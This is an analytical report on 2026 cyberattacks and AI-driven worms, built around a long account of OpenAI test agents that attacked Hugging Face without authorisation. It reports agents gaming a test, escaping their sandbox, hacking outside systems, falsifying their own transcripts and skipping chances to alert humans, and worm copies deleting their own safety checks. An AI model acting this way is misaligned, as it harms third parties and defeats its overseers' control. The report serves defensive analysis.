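The large heating plant had shown signs of an intruder since March, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out the December attack. On 29 December the attackers tried to erase the data on the plant's computers, but its security software blocked them. At the second plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff responded quickly, and the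 plant's customers kept their heating.

The attackers had enough access to the farms that they might have interrupted generation, but CERT Polska writes that losing all 30 at once would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at that time. The attack never started a cascade. The damage did not spread between farms, and the grid had enough reserve capacity to do without them.

CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group that it and others link to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. Either attribution suggests that the attackers had a state's support.

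### Refrigerators in France

Early on Monday 12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems at French food shops and made them heat up. The Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. Some equipment caught fire. Paris prosecutors say the attackers also switched off the alarms meant to warn staff, according to World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*. One Paris shop saved most of its fruit and vegetables because a supplier received an alert at 4 a.m., but its frozen food had already spoiled.

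A cyberattack that shut down refrigerators in French supermarkets affected more than 400 shops at two retail groups on the first day, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, later put the total at around 700 sites, from supermarkets to butchers. The Intermarché chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day. If it lost €30 million across its roughly 300 affected shops, each lost about €100,000. Shops were restocking by Wednesday, but ANSSI warned that the attack was probably still under way.

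This was not a cascade either, because the attack did not spread from shop to shop. The attackers could reach hundreds at once because many shops used the same few kinds of remotely controlled equipment. One manufacturer of this equipment did not say how many of its systems were affected, so it is hard to tell whether the 700 sites were most of the vulnerable sites or a small part of them.

KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that on 9 November ANSSI blamed Iranian military hackers for the fridge attacks and said they had also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". The agency cited the servers the attackers used, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. Paris prosecutors are investigating the head of a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and his two deputies, and cite internet addresses that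 lead to Iran. The servers and addresses are stronger evidence than the traces of Farsi, which anyone could have planted. Iran calls the accusations baseless.

People without state backing might have been able to carry out the attack. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, said it was so simple that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*). He said this before France accused Iran, but he could still be right, since states use simple methods too. If he is right, the French case is better evidence than Poland or Ukraine that a few people can cause physical damage at hundreds of sites in one night.

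Similar attacks followed elsewhere. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* (2026) reports trouble at more than 100 shops in several European countries on 2 November, though no link to the French attack has been established. Around the same time, an attack hit a refrigeration system at a major French blood bank, and employees had to act quickly to save the blood.

### The claim about a Chinese AI model

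On 12 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that the French attack "was a Chinese model", used by Iranians. According to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*, he called Chinese models dangerous because they lack guardrails. He did not name the model or publish any evidence, and he spoke of 150 shops rather than 700. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* objected to the lack of technical evidence. The Chinese state owns Global Times, so the paper has an obvious interest, but its objection is correct. Bessent may have seen secret intelligence, but until somebody publishes it, his claim should carry very little weight.

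The evidence that Iranian hackers use AI in general is somewhat better. In early December, ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reported that researchers had found signs that a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard was building AI models into its attack systems. The researchers saw possible links to servers running Claude, an American model, but nobody has shown that Claude was used in an attack.

Ynet also describes a test in which researchers at the Israeli security firm Claroty used AI to reproduce, in 28 minutes, some work on industrial refrigeration that had originally taken about half a year. The test suggests that AI could quickly give attackers some of the specialist knowledge they used to lack, although reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one, and Claroty sells protection against such attacks.

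### From access to lasting harm

| Event | Cause | Who or what was affected | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hackers linked to Russia | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to about 6 hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Hackers linked to Russia | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption | A little over an hour |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Technical and planning failures | Tens of millions of people | About 12 to 15.5 hours |
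| Poland, 2025 | Hackers linked to Russia | Over 30 energy sites, with no blackout | A short interruption at one plant |
| France, 2026 | Hackers whom France links to Iran | About 700 food shops and other sites | Restocking within about two days |

Slammer could infect 75,000 machines with the same packet because they all ran the same software. Industrial sites vary much more. The hackers in Poland found equipment from several manufacturers and had to treat each kind differently, and some devices survived because their configuration was specific to the site. An attack that has to change from site to site spreads slowly, if it spreads at all. AI may weaken this limit more than the others, because much of the extra work is learning how unfamiliar equipment behaves.

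People who can operate equipment by hand also limit such failures, though they help more with recovery than in the first few seconds. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand after the hackers disabled their computers. In Spain, manual switching was far too slow to stop the collapse. Automating it would help against the next voltage rise, but if the automatic control depended on a network, it might also give attackers a new target.

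Protective devices on a power grid disconnect machines to prevent lasting damage. They often respond to a physical quantity such as voltage or temperature, so they can work whether the cause is a storm, a mistake or a hacker. An attacker who only triggers these devices causes a blackout that operators can reverse within hours or days. To black out a country for months, the attacker would have to defeat the devices and destroy many large machines that are slow to replace. No publicly known cyberattack has done this to a power grid.

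A short power failure can still do permanent harm outside the grid. A hospital patient may depend on a machine whose backup power fails, and a blood bank that loses its stock can't replace it as quickly as a supermarket can.

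## The experimental AI worm of June 2026

The hackers in Poland had to adapt their attack to each kind of equipment. In June 2026, a team from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow published a preprint about a worm that adapts its attacks automatically. It uses an AI model to analyze each machine it reaches and choose a suitable attack. In tests, it copied itself to most of a small network within a week, which is very slow for a worm.

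### The experiment

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network of 33 virtual machines, built to resemble a company's network and cut off from the internet. It included Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The team planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were well-known software flaws, and others were everyday mistakes such as leaving a default password in place.

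The worm started on one additional machine and had no information about the others. It used an open-weight model from 2025 (one whose files anyone can download and run) that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The team did not retrain the model, and nobody helped the worm once it had started. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
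|---|---|---|
| Found the machine's weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control of the machine | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy there | 20.4 | 62% |

The preprint gives the share of machines taken over as 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher number seems to be a slip, since dividing 23.1 by 31.3 instead of 33 gives 73.8%. A set-up error also made one machine impossible to break into in 10 of the 15 runs, so the worm took over slightly more than 70% of the machines it could have broken into.

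Most of the worm's attempts to take over a machine failed. Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate, but their list of attempts on each machine adds up to 337 successes out of 996, or about a third. The 44% probably leaves out attempts in which the worm never identified the right weakness. The worm made up for its failures by trying again, often from a different copy. It took over each of 15 machines in at least 13 of the 15 runs, but took over each of two others only once, despite about 50 attempts on each.

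The outbreak was a true cascade. On average the chains were about five copies long, and in two runs they reached seven.

### A doubling time of about 38 hours

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Over the full week, counting the machine it started on, it grew from 1 machine to about 21:

- log₂ 21 is about 4.4 doublings.
- 168 hours divided by 4.4 is about 38 hours per doubling.

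Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 16,000 times as fast as the Toronto worm. Code Red and the package worm ChainDrop both doubled in roughly 40 minutes, more than 50 times as fast as the Toronto worm. The Toronto worm is slower because it needs hundreds of responses from its AI model for each machine it attacks.

The 38-hour figure is a crude average, because the worm's growth wasn't exponential and so had no fixed doubling time. According to Guan and colleagues, growth was linear at first and then slowed as the worm ran out of easy machines. Reaching half the network in five days means adding about one machine every eight hours. At that rate, the first four doublings take 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, which adds up to five days. A network of 33 machines also has room for only about five doublings.

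In a larger network, it would matter a lot whether growth was linear or exponential. A worm that doubled every 38 hours would take about 25 days to reach 75,000 machines, the number Slammer infected, while one that added three machines a day would take 68 years. The experiment is too small to show which growth pattern is closer to the truth.

The growth model predicts exponential growth at first, but growth may have stayed linear here because the copies shared a fixed amount of computing power. The team ran all 15 experiments simultaneously on 30 graphics processors, which let each worm make roughly 10 requests to the AI model at once. Once a worm had more than 10 copies, some may have had to wait. A real worm could add computing power by capturing machines with suitable processors. The shared processors may also have helped the worm early on, because a real worm might start with only one.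 Guan and colleagues warn that their timings may be too fast for that case.

Either way, people would have time to act, since a security team that responded within a day would find the worm on about four machines. But security teams don't always notice an intruder that quickly. Grafana Labs took five days to confirm a break-in in May 2026, and in five days this worm had spread to half the network.

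### No single patch stops it

One patch protects a machine from an ordinary worm that uses a single flaw. In the Toronto network, only one of the 33 machines had the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya used, so patching it would have protected that machine but left the other 32 as vulnerable as before.

An ordinary worm costs its makers almost nothing per victim, but it can only repeat the attacks they built into it. Skilled attackers can adapt to each target, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable ones. A worm that adapts by itself and runs on its victims' processors makes it worthwhile to attack machines that skilled attackers would ignore.

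The worm could also use flaws that became public after its AI model's training had ended. Three machines had such flaws, published in April and May 2026. Given the published information about them, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could use a new flaw within hours of its publication. This is plausible, but the team supplied the information, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a worm could find and use it on its own.

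The worm would also be hard to switch off. AI companies can block users who misuse their models, but nobody can block the use of an open-weight model running on hijacked machines. A built-in check like the one that stopped WannaCry might not help either. In the Toronto tests, copies of the worm sometimes edited their own code to remove a check that was stopping them from running. They also deleted entries from a list of machines they were not supposed to attack. Nobody had instructed them to do either. The team had assumed that a worm in full control of a machine could disable any safeguard on it, so they relied on barriers outside the virtual machines, and those barriers held.

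A lucky find sped up the worm in one further run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results. They had mistakenly left a file of administrator passwords where the worm could find it. The worm shared the passwords among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down but missed one, which still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. A single missed credential also undid Grafana Labs' clean-up.

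### What the test left out

The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had a weakness that the worm could in principle use. The network had no security software, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. For at least two machines, the team supplied an ordinary user's login, so the worm only had to go from that access to full control.

If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent just as long failing on each of the others, it would need ten times as many attempts per victim. By this rough calculation, it would take about 50 days instead of five to capture the same number of machines. It might give up on sound machines sooner, but the extra attempts would also give defenders more chances to notice it.

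Every machine in the test could also reach every other machine directly. Companies often divide their networks into sections and control the traffic between them. On their laboratory's website, Guan and colleagues call their layout a worst case and say that even basic divisions would limit the worm substantially.

The most important omission is that no copy of the worm had to set up the AI model on a captured machine in the 15 main runs, so those runs did not show that the worm can sustain itself. All the copies used the team's own processors and sent their requests through the machine where the outbreak began, so disconnecting that machine would presumably have stopped the outbreak. The team tested the setup step separately, on machines to which it had given the worm full access, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. All the parts therefore work, but nobody has shown them working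 together over a week. In an office with no suitable processors, such a worm would also have to keep contacting machines elsewhere, and defenders could cut that connection.

Some of the team's choices made the worm weaker than it could have been. It used a fairly small AI model that was no longer among the best. It made no attempt to hide and left traces that ordinary network monitoring could pick up. Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal version could use the same reasoning to cover its tracks.

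The experiment also provides some evidence on whether a few people are enough to start a cascade. The preprint has six authors, far fewer people than the organisations behind NotPetya employ. But the six are specialists, and much of the worm's success came from software they built around the AI model. They have not published that software or named the model, and they say the worm has never run outside the laboratory.

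### How practitioners replied

The three security practitioners whom TechTarget interviewed, all from companies that sell security or software products, took the work seriously but saw no cause for panic. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet said real networks have old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that obstruct attackers, so a worm would spread less easily there than in a laboratory. He thought criminals were more likely to use AI to improve individual stages of an attack. Martin Reynolds of Harness agreed that the worm itself mattered less than the general move towards autonomous attacks.

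Mike Wilkes of Aikido argued that the mess helps the worm, because old systems and forgotten devices are where large companies tend to have the known flaws and weak passwords it uses. Both men can be right, since mess probably makes each step slower and less reliable but also gives the worm more places to get in. Wilkes also assumed that an attacker was already working on the same idea. He advised doing the routine things well, such as knowing what is on the network, removing default passwords and dividing the network into sections.

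Guan and colleagues expect the worm's failures to become less common. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* quotes their explanation that most failures came from badly written attack code, not from a bad choice of strategy. In 66% of the failed takeovers, the worm found the right weakness and chose a suitable method but made mistakes in the code. In another 25%, it identified the kind of weakness to look for but didn't find its exact location. Their expectation is reasonable because AI models have been getting better at writing code.

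Better code alone would not make the worm fast. If about a third of attempts succeed now, a worm that never failed would spread roughly three times as fast, or somewhat faster if failed attempts take longer than successful ones. Its doubling time would fall from 38 hours to around 13, still thousands of times longer than Slammer's. To spread much faster, it would have to spend less time on each machine or attack many more at once. Guan and colleagues expect better hardware and more efficient models to shorten the time, but they don't estimate by how much.

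### How fast the gap could close

Tests of the strongest AI models give some idea of how quickly they are improving at this kind of work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

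Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first completed an average of 22 of the simulated attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10.

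These simulations share some of the Toronto experiment's limits. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The scores measure how often a model finishes the attack, not how quickly. AISI tests whether a model can break into a network but doesn't test whether it can copy itself there.

AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that this length doubled in 4.7 months. AISI's researchers warned against reading any single result as a precise measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But they noted that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

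This trend describes how long a task a model can manage, and a model that can manage longer tasks doesn't necessarily finish short ones sooner. Nobody has yet measured whether speed improves as quickly as ability. If it did, the worm's doubling time would halve every 4.7 months, falling from 38 hours to one hour in about two years. A response after half a day, which would be soon enough against the Toronto worm, would then come after 12 doublings.

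A worm that runs on stolen machines also can't use the best closed models, because their owners don't release the model files, so it can't match them until there is an open-weight model of similar ability. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues provided a direct comparison in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested whether AI models could break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there.

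| Model | Open-weight? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 81% |

By May 2026, a small open-weight model that runs on one graphics processor did much better on this test than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were leading models in 2025. On this measure, open-weight models were about a year behind at most. They were still far behind Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Opus 4.6's score by around early 2027. This estimate could easily be wrong because it relies on one test that covers four kinds of weakness.

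The closed models in this test set up a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copying themselves. That copy could then attack the next machine. An outbreak that began with Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore presumably continue at Qwen's lower success rate. Only the first step would depend on a model that its owner could switch off.

### Worms that spread between AI agents

Other researchers in 2026 studied worms that infect AI agents. An infected agent sends messages that lead other agents to adopt harmful instructions and pass them on. The worm does not need the usual kind of software flaw, because the agents do what the messages tell them.

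*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such a worm on OpenClaw, a free platform for running personal AI agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials on a private test network, the worm succeeded 63% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the worm survived a restart of the agent, carried out its harmful instructions and sent itself on. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84% depending on which of five AI models ran the agent. In separate tests, the worm spread along chains of up to five agents, the longest tested. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on a different platform.

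Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm might spread through 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others in every round of messages. With the model that was easiest to infect, each infected agent would then infect

5 × 0.84 = 4.2

others per round, and the worm would reach nearly all the agents in seven or eight rounds. With the most resistant model the number is 5 × 0.40 = 2, and about 95% of agents would still end up infected. But the five contacts are an assumption, and the result depends on them. If each agent contacted only one other per round, and operators cleaned half the infected agents in the same time, the outbreak would die out, as the growth model predicts. A round also has no fixed length, so the projection doesn't give a doubling time in hours.

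The team gives several reasons a real outbreak would be slower and less successful. Real channels carry other messages that would distract agents from the harmful ones, and people might notice strange requests and step in. Some operators use stricter settings than the defaults. The worm's messages followed fixed templates, so different wording could have produced higher or lower rates.

OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm in every trial by confining an agent's changes to a temporary workspace. The team found 82 readable configuration files on GitHub, and none had the setting turned on. These files may not be typical, since most people don't publish their settings, but they suggest that an available defence can go largely unused.

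Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report similar results on three other platforms, which they do not name because the makers are still fixing the problems. Their worm infected three agents in a row on each platform, and in one chain that crossed between platforms, without any human action after the first message. They give a success rate of 100% for two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. That figure means little because their table doesn't include the number of trials and both models are old by 2026 standards.

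Zha and Wang argue that the speed of such a worm depends mainly on how often agents check for scheduled tasks. If they check every few minutes, the worm could reach every connected agent within minutes. This is a prediction, since the results table lists the lengths of the chains but no times. It is plausible because infecting an agent takes only a short exchange of messages, while the Toronto worm needs hundreds of steps for each machine. The main limit would then be the number of connected agents with weak settings. OpenClaw has 40,000 installations, about half the number of machines Slammer infected, and not all of them communicate with one another.

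## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Researchers had designed the worms in those experiments to spread. In July 2026, however, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack anyone outside their test. They broke into parts of the platform. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. In an August technical report, OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

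### From a routine test to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

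Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so reached the internet, other organisations' systems and one another without permission.

The times below come from OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's reconstruction (as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The independent investigation dates the start of the test to 7 July in one passage and 8 July in another. The earliest records the investigators examined begin late on 7 July.

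| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI staff start tests that involve tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin to exchange messages |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent obtains internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs a command on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents suddenly stop |
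| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in the reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the attackers were its own agents |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). These actions spanned four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly the last two and a half inside the company's systems. The daily count peaked at 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, or about five actions a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents probably took more actions than these counts show, since Hugging Face could count only those it recovered.

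The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also altered a private copy of some code, but the change never reached the version that Hugging Face runs.

### How the behaviour spread among the agents

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

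In the three hours after the first message, the number of agents posting on the board grew from one to 53. That is 5.7 doublings, or one about every 31 minutes, close to the rate of the Code Red worm. Over the next three hours the number rose only to 76, about half a doubling. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI started new batches.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved, and that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. The vulnerable agents therefore seem to have been mainly those that were stuck and had plenty of time left.

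The attack spread among the board's users within hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July. The first 20% were probably doing preparatory work, which the investigators counted as taking part. At 04:38 one agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and by 05:04 the means of access were on the board for the others to use. The share began to rise steeply at about 06:00, and more agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour. By 16:00 most of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

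The growth model gives a rough doubling time for this rise. In the model, the ratio of participants to non-participants, i / (1 − i), is multiplied by e^(Kt) over a time t. A rise from 20% to 90% takes this ratio from 0.25 to 9, a factor of 36. If that took the whole 11.4 hours from 04:38 to 16:00:

- K = ln 36 / 11.4, or about 0.31 an hour.
- The doubling time is 0.69 / 0.31, or about 2.2 hours.

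If the rise ended sooner, the doubling time was shorter. But in the model, each participant recruits others one at a time, whereas these agents could all read the same board. One successful post could reach hundreds of them at once, much as one faulty file reached CrowdStrike's customers. The agents then added their own discoveries, which gave others more reason to join, so the event combined a shared source with a true cascade.

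The figures of 90% and 58% (700 out of 1,200) differ because they cover different groups. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The 1,200 include every agent that used the board over five days, some of which had presumably stopped using it before the attack began.

Most agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack would help with the test. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote as they joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn how the test was scored and only 25 had received an assignment from another agent, with some agents in both groups. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six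 agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

### How the investigators measured this

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

Most transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read in the time they had, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, to search them for signs that an agent had taken part. They did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule that out. It did make mistakes, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

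The transcripts also lacked exact times for each action, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. A few were off by hours, but errors that large would have to be common for the rise to have taken days rather than hours.

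The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The false entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts OpenAI supplied for the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided a larger set with a little over 90%.

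The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the larger set. Their findings about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

### Hours, days and more than a week

The behaviour spread among the agents within hours, but they needed about two days from their first recorded action to obtain any of Hugging Face's internal data. They took another 11 and a half hours to run a command on the company's systems. It then took them under 13 hours to go from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several places.

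Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to AI models that sort through its security alerts. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, more than two days after they first got in. By then the attack had spread to nearly every agent it was likely to reach.

Recognising the source took much longer. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first obtained Hugging Face's data and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

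According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI was investigating a separate alert about its own network when it found Hugging Face login credentials that its agents had collected. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI says Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their evidence.

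OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents that were using an earlier message board in the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

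This delay is the most worrying of the three in a fast cascade. Hugging Face could protect itself but could not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. They then attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they took control of part of its research network. If there were many victims, each would have to find and remove the agents separately until somebody identified the source. Even the experimental Toronto worm, which doubled only every 38 hours, would grow about fiftyfold in nine days if it kept that pace.

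Conditions for finding the source were also unusually good. OpenAI had detailed records and no reason to protect an attacker, the agents made little effort to hide from people, and the two companies were willing to talk to each other. A criminal group would try to hide the evidence and would not help the victim investigate.

Defenders can sometimes stop a cascade without knowing who started it, as Marcus Hutchins did with WannaCry. This is easier when every copy behaves the same way. The agents at OpenAI kept looking for new routes, so blocking one route or erasing their messages did not stop them for long.

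### What kept the damage small

Many of the agents' attempts failed, though neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI has published a failure rate. The agents never found a general way to fool the test, and some crashed their own systems while trying. They also got in one another's way. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

The agents' narrow aim probably mattered more. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the passage Schneier quotes. The investigators concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents had little use for most of what they could reach. One noted that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk.

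The attack did not serve its purpose. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

Luck also helped. Many agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, some nine hours after an agent first ran a command at Hugging Face. All 11 agents that the investigators' AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. Activity fell sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

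Nobody has reported that the agents copied their AI models to other computers, as the experimental worm of June was meant to do. The agents ran programs on outside machines, but the models controlling those programs stayed at OpenAI, so OpenAI could switch them off. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Shutting down the whole family of research models took longer, and OpenAI found one last version still running on 29 July.

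### Which limits would hold against people who meant harm

An attack directed by people would not have this narrow aim, because they would choose the target and the kind of damage. Some agents might refuse to obey them, but the agents' ethical objections did little to slow the attack in July.

Failures would still slow a group that wanted its agents to attack, though perhaps less than they slowed OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's agents first had to get out of a closed test environment and improvise a way to communicate. The group could start its agents on the open internet with tools for working together, which might save a day or two. Better models would also probably fail less often.

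The lack of self-copying would still help for now, because nobody has yet shown that an AI model can sustain an outbreak by copying itself.

Nobody could switch off agents that ran on an open-weight model. Attackers who used a company's model would risk losing access and would face the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This is the company's own result, and it may not apply to users who deliberately try to get around the safeguards.

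Access to computing power may be the best remaining limit on what a small group could do. OpenAI has kept the agents' budgets confidential, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI access to analyse what the agents had done, and running hundreds of agents for days on such a capable model would probably also be expensive. A few people with little money would have to run fewer agents, use a weaker model or steal the computing power, though this limit will weaken as models become cheaper to run. The incident is therefore good evidence that a handful of staff at a rich AI company can set off such an attack by accident, but weaker evidence about small groups elsewhere. The ARTEX intrusions, which began in August, are a better test of deliberate misuse.

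### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI announced tighter limits on what agents in tests can reach, with several independent barriers in case one fails. It also expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

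A one-hour delay would have been short enough in July. With a doubling time of 31 minutes, the number of agents on the message board would have grown from one to about four in that time. OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

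The new rule about pausing tests may matter more than the monitors. On 27 June, staff had traced the alert to the right internal test and decided to let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing a test rather than stopping it. OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt a given type of test across the company and a system to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert.

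## The ARTEX intrusions of August to November 2026

ARTEX is a free program that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. The people who used it in the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face meant to break into their targets, whereas nobody at OpenAI had wanted the Hugging Face break-in. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the main points of the alert. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, health care providers and others. Some had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access", the kind of control an administrator has, "in under three hours". The FBI also warned that people with little technical skill could use ARTEX to attack many targets at once.

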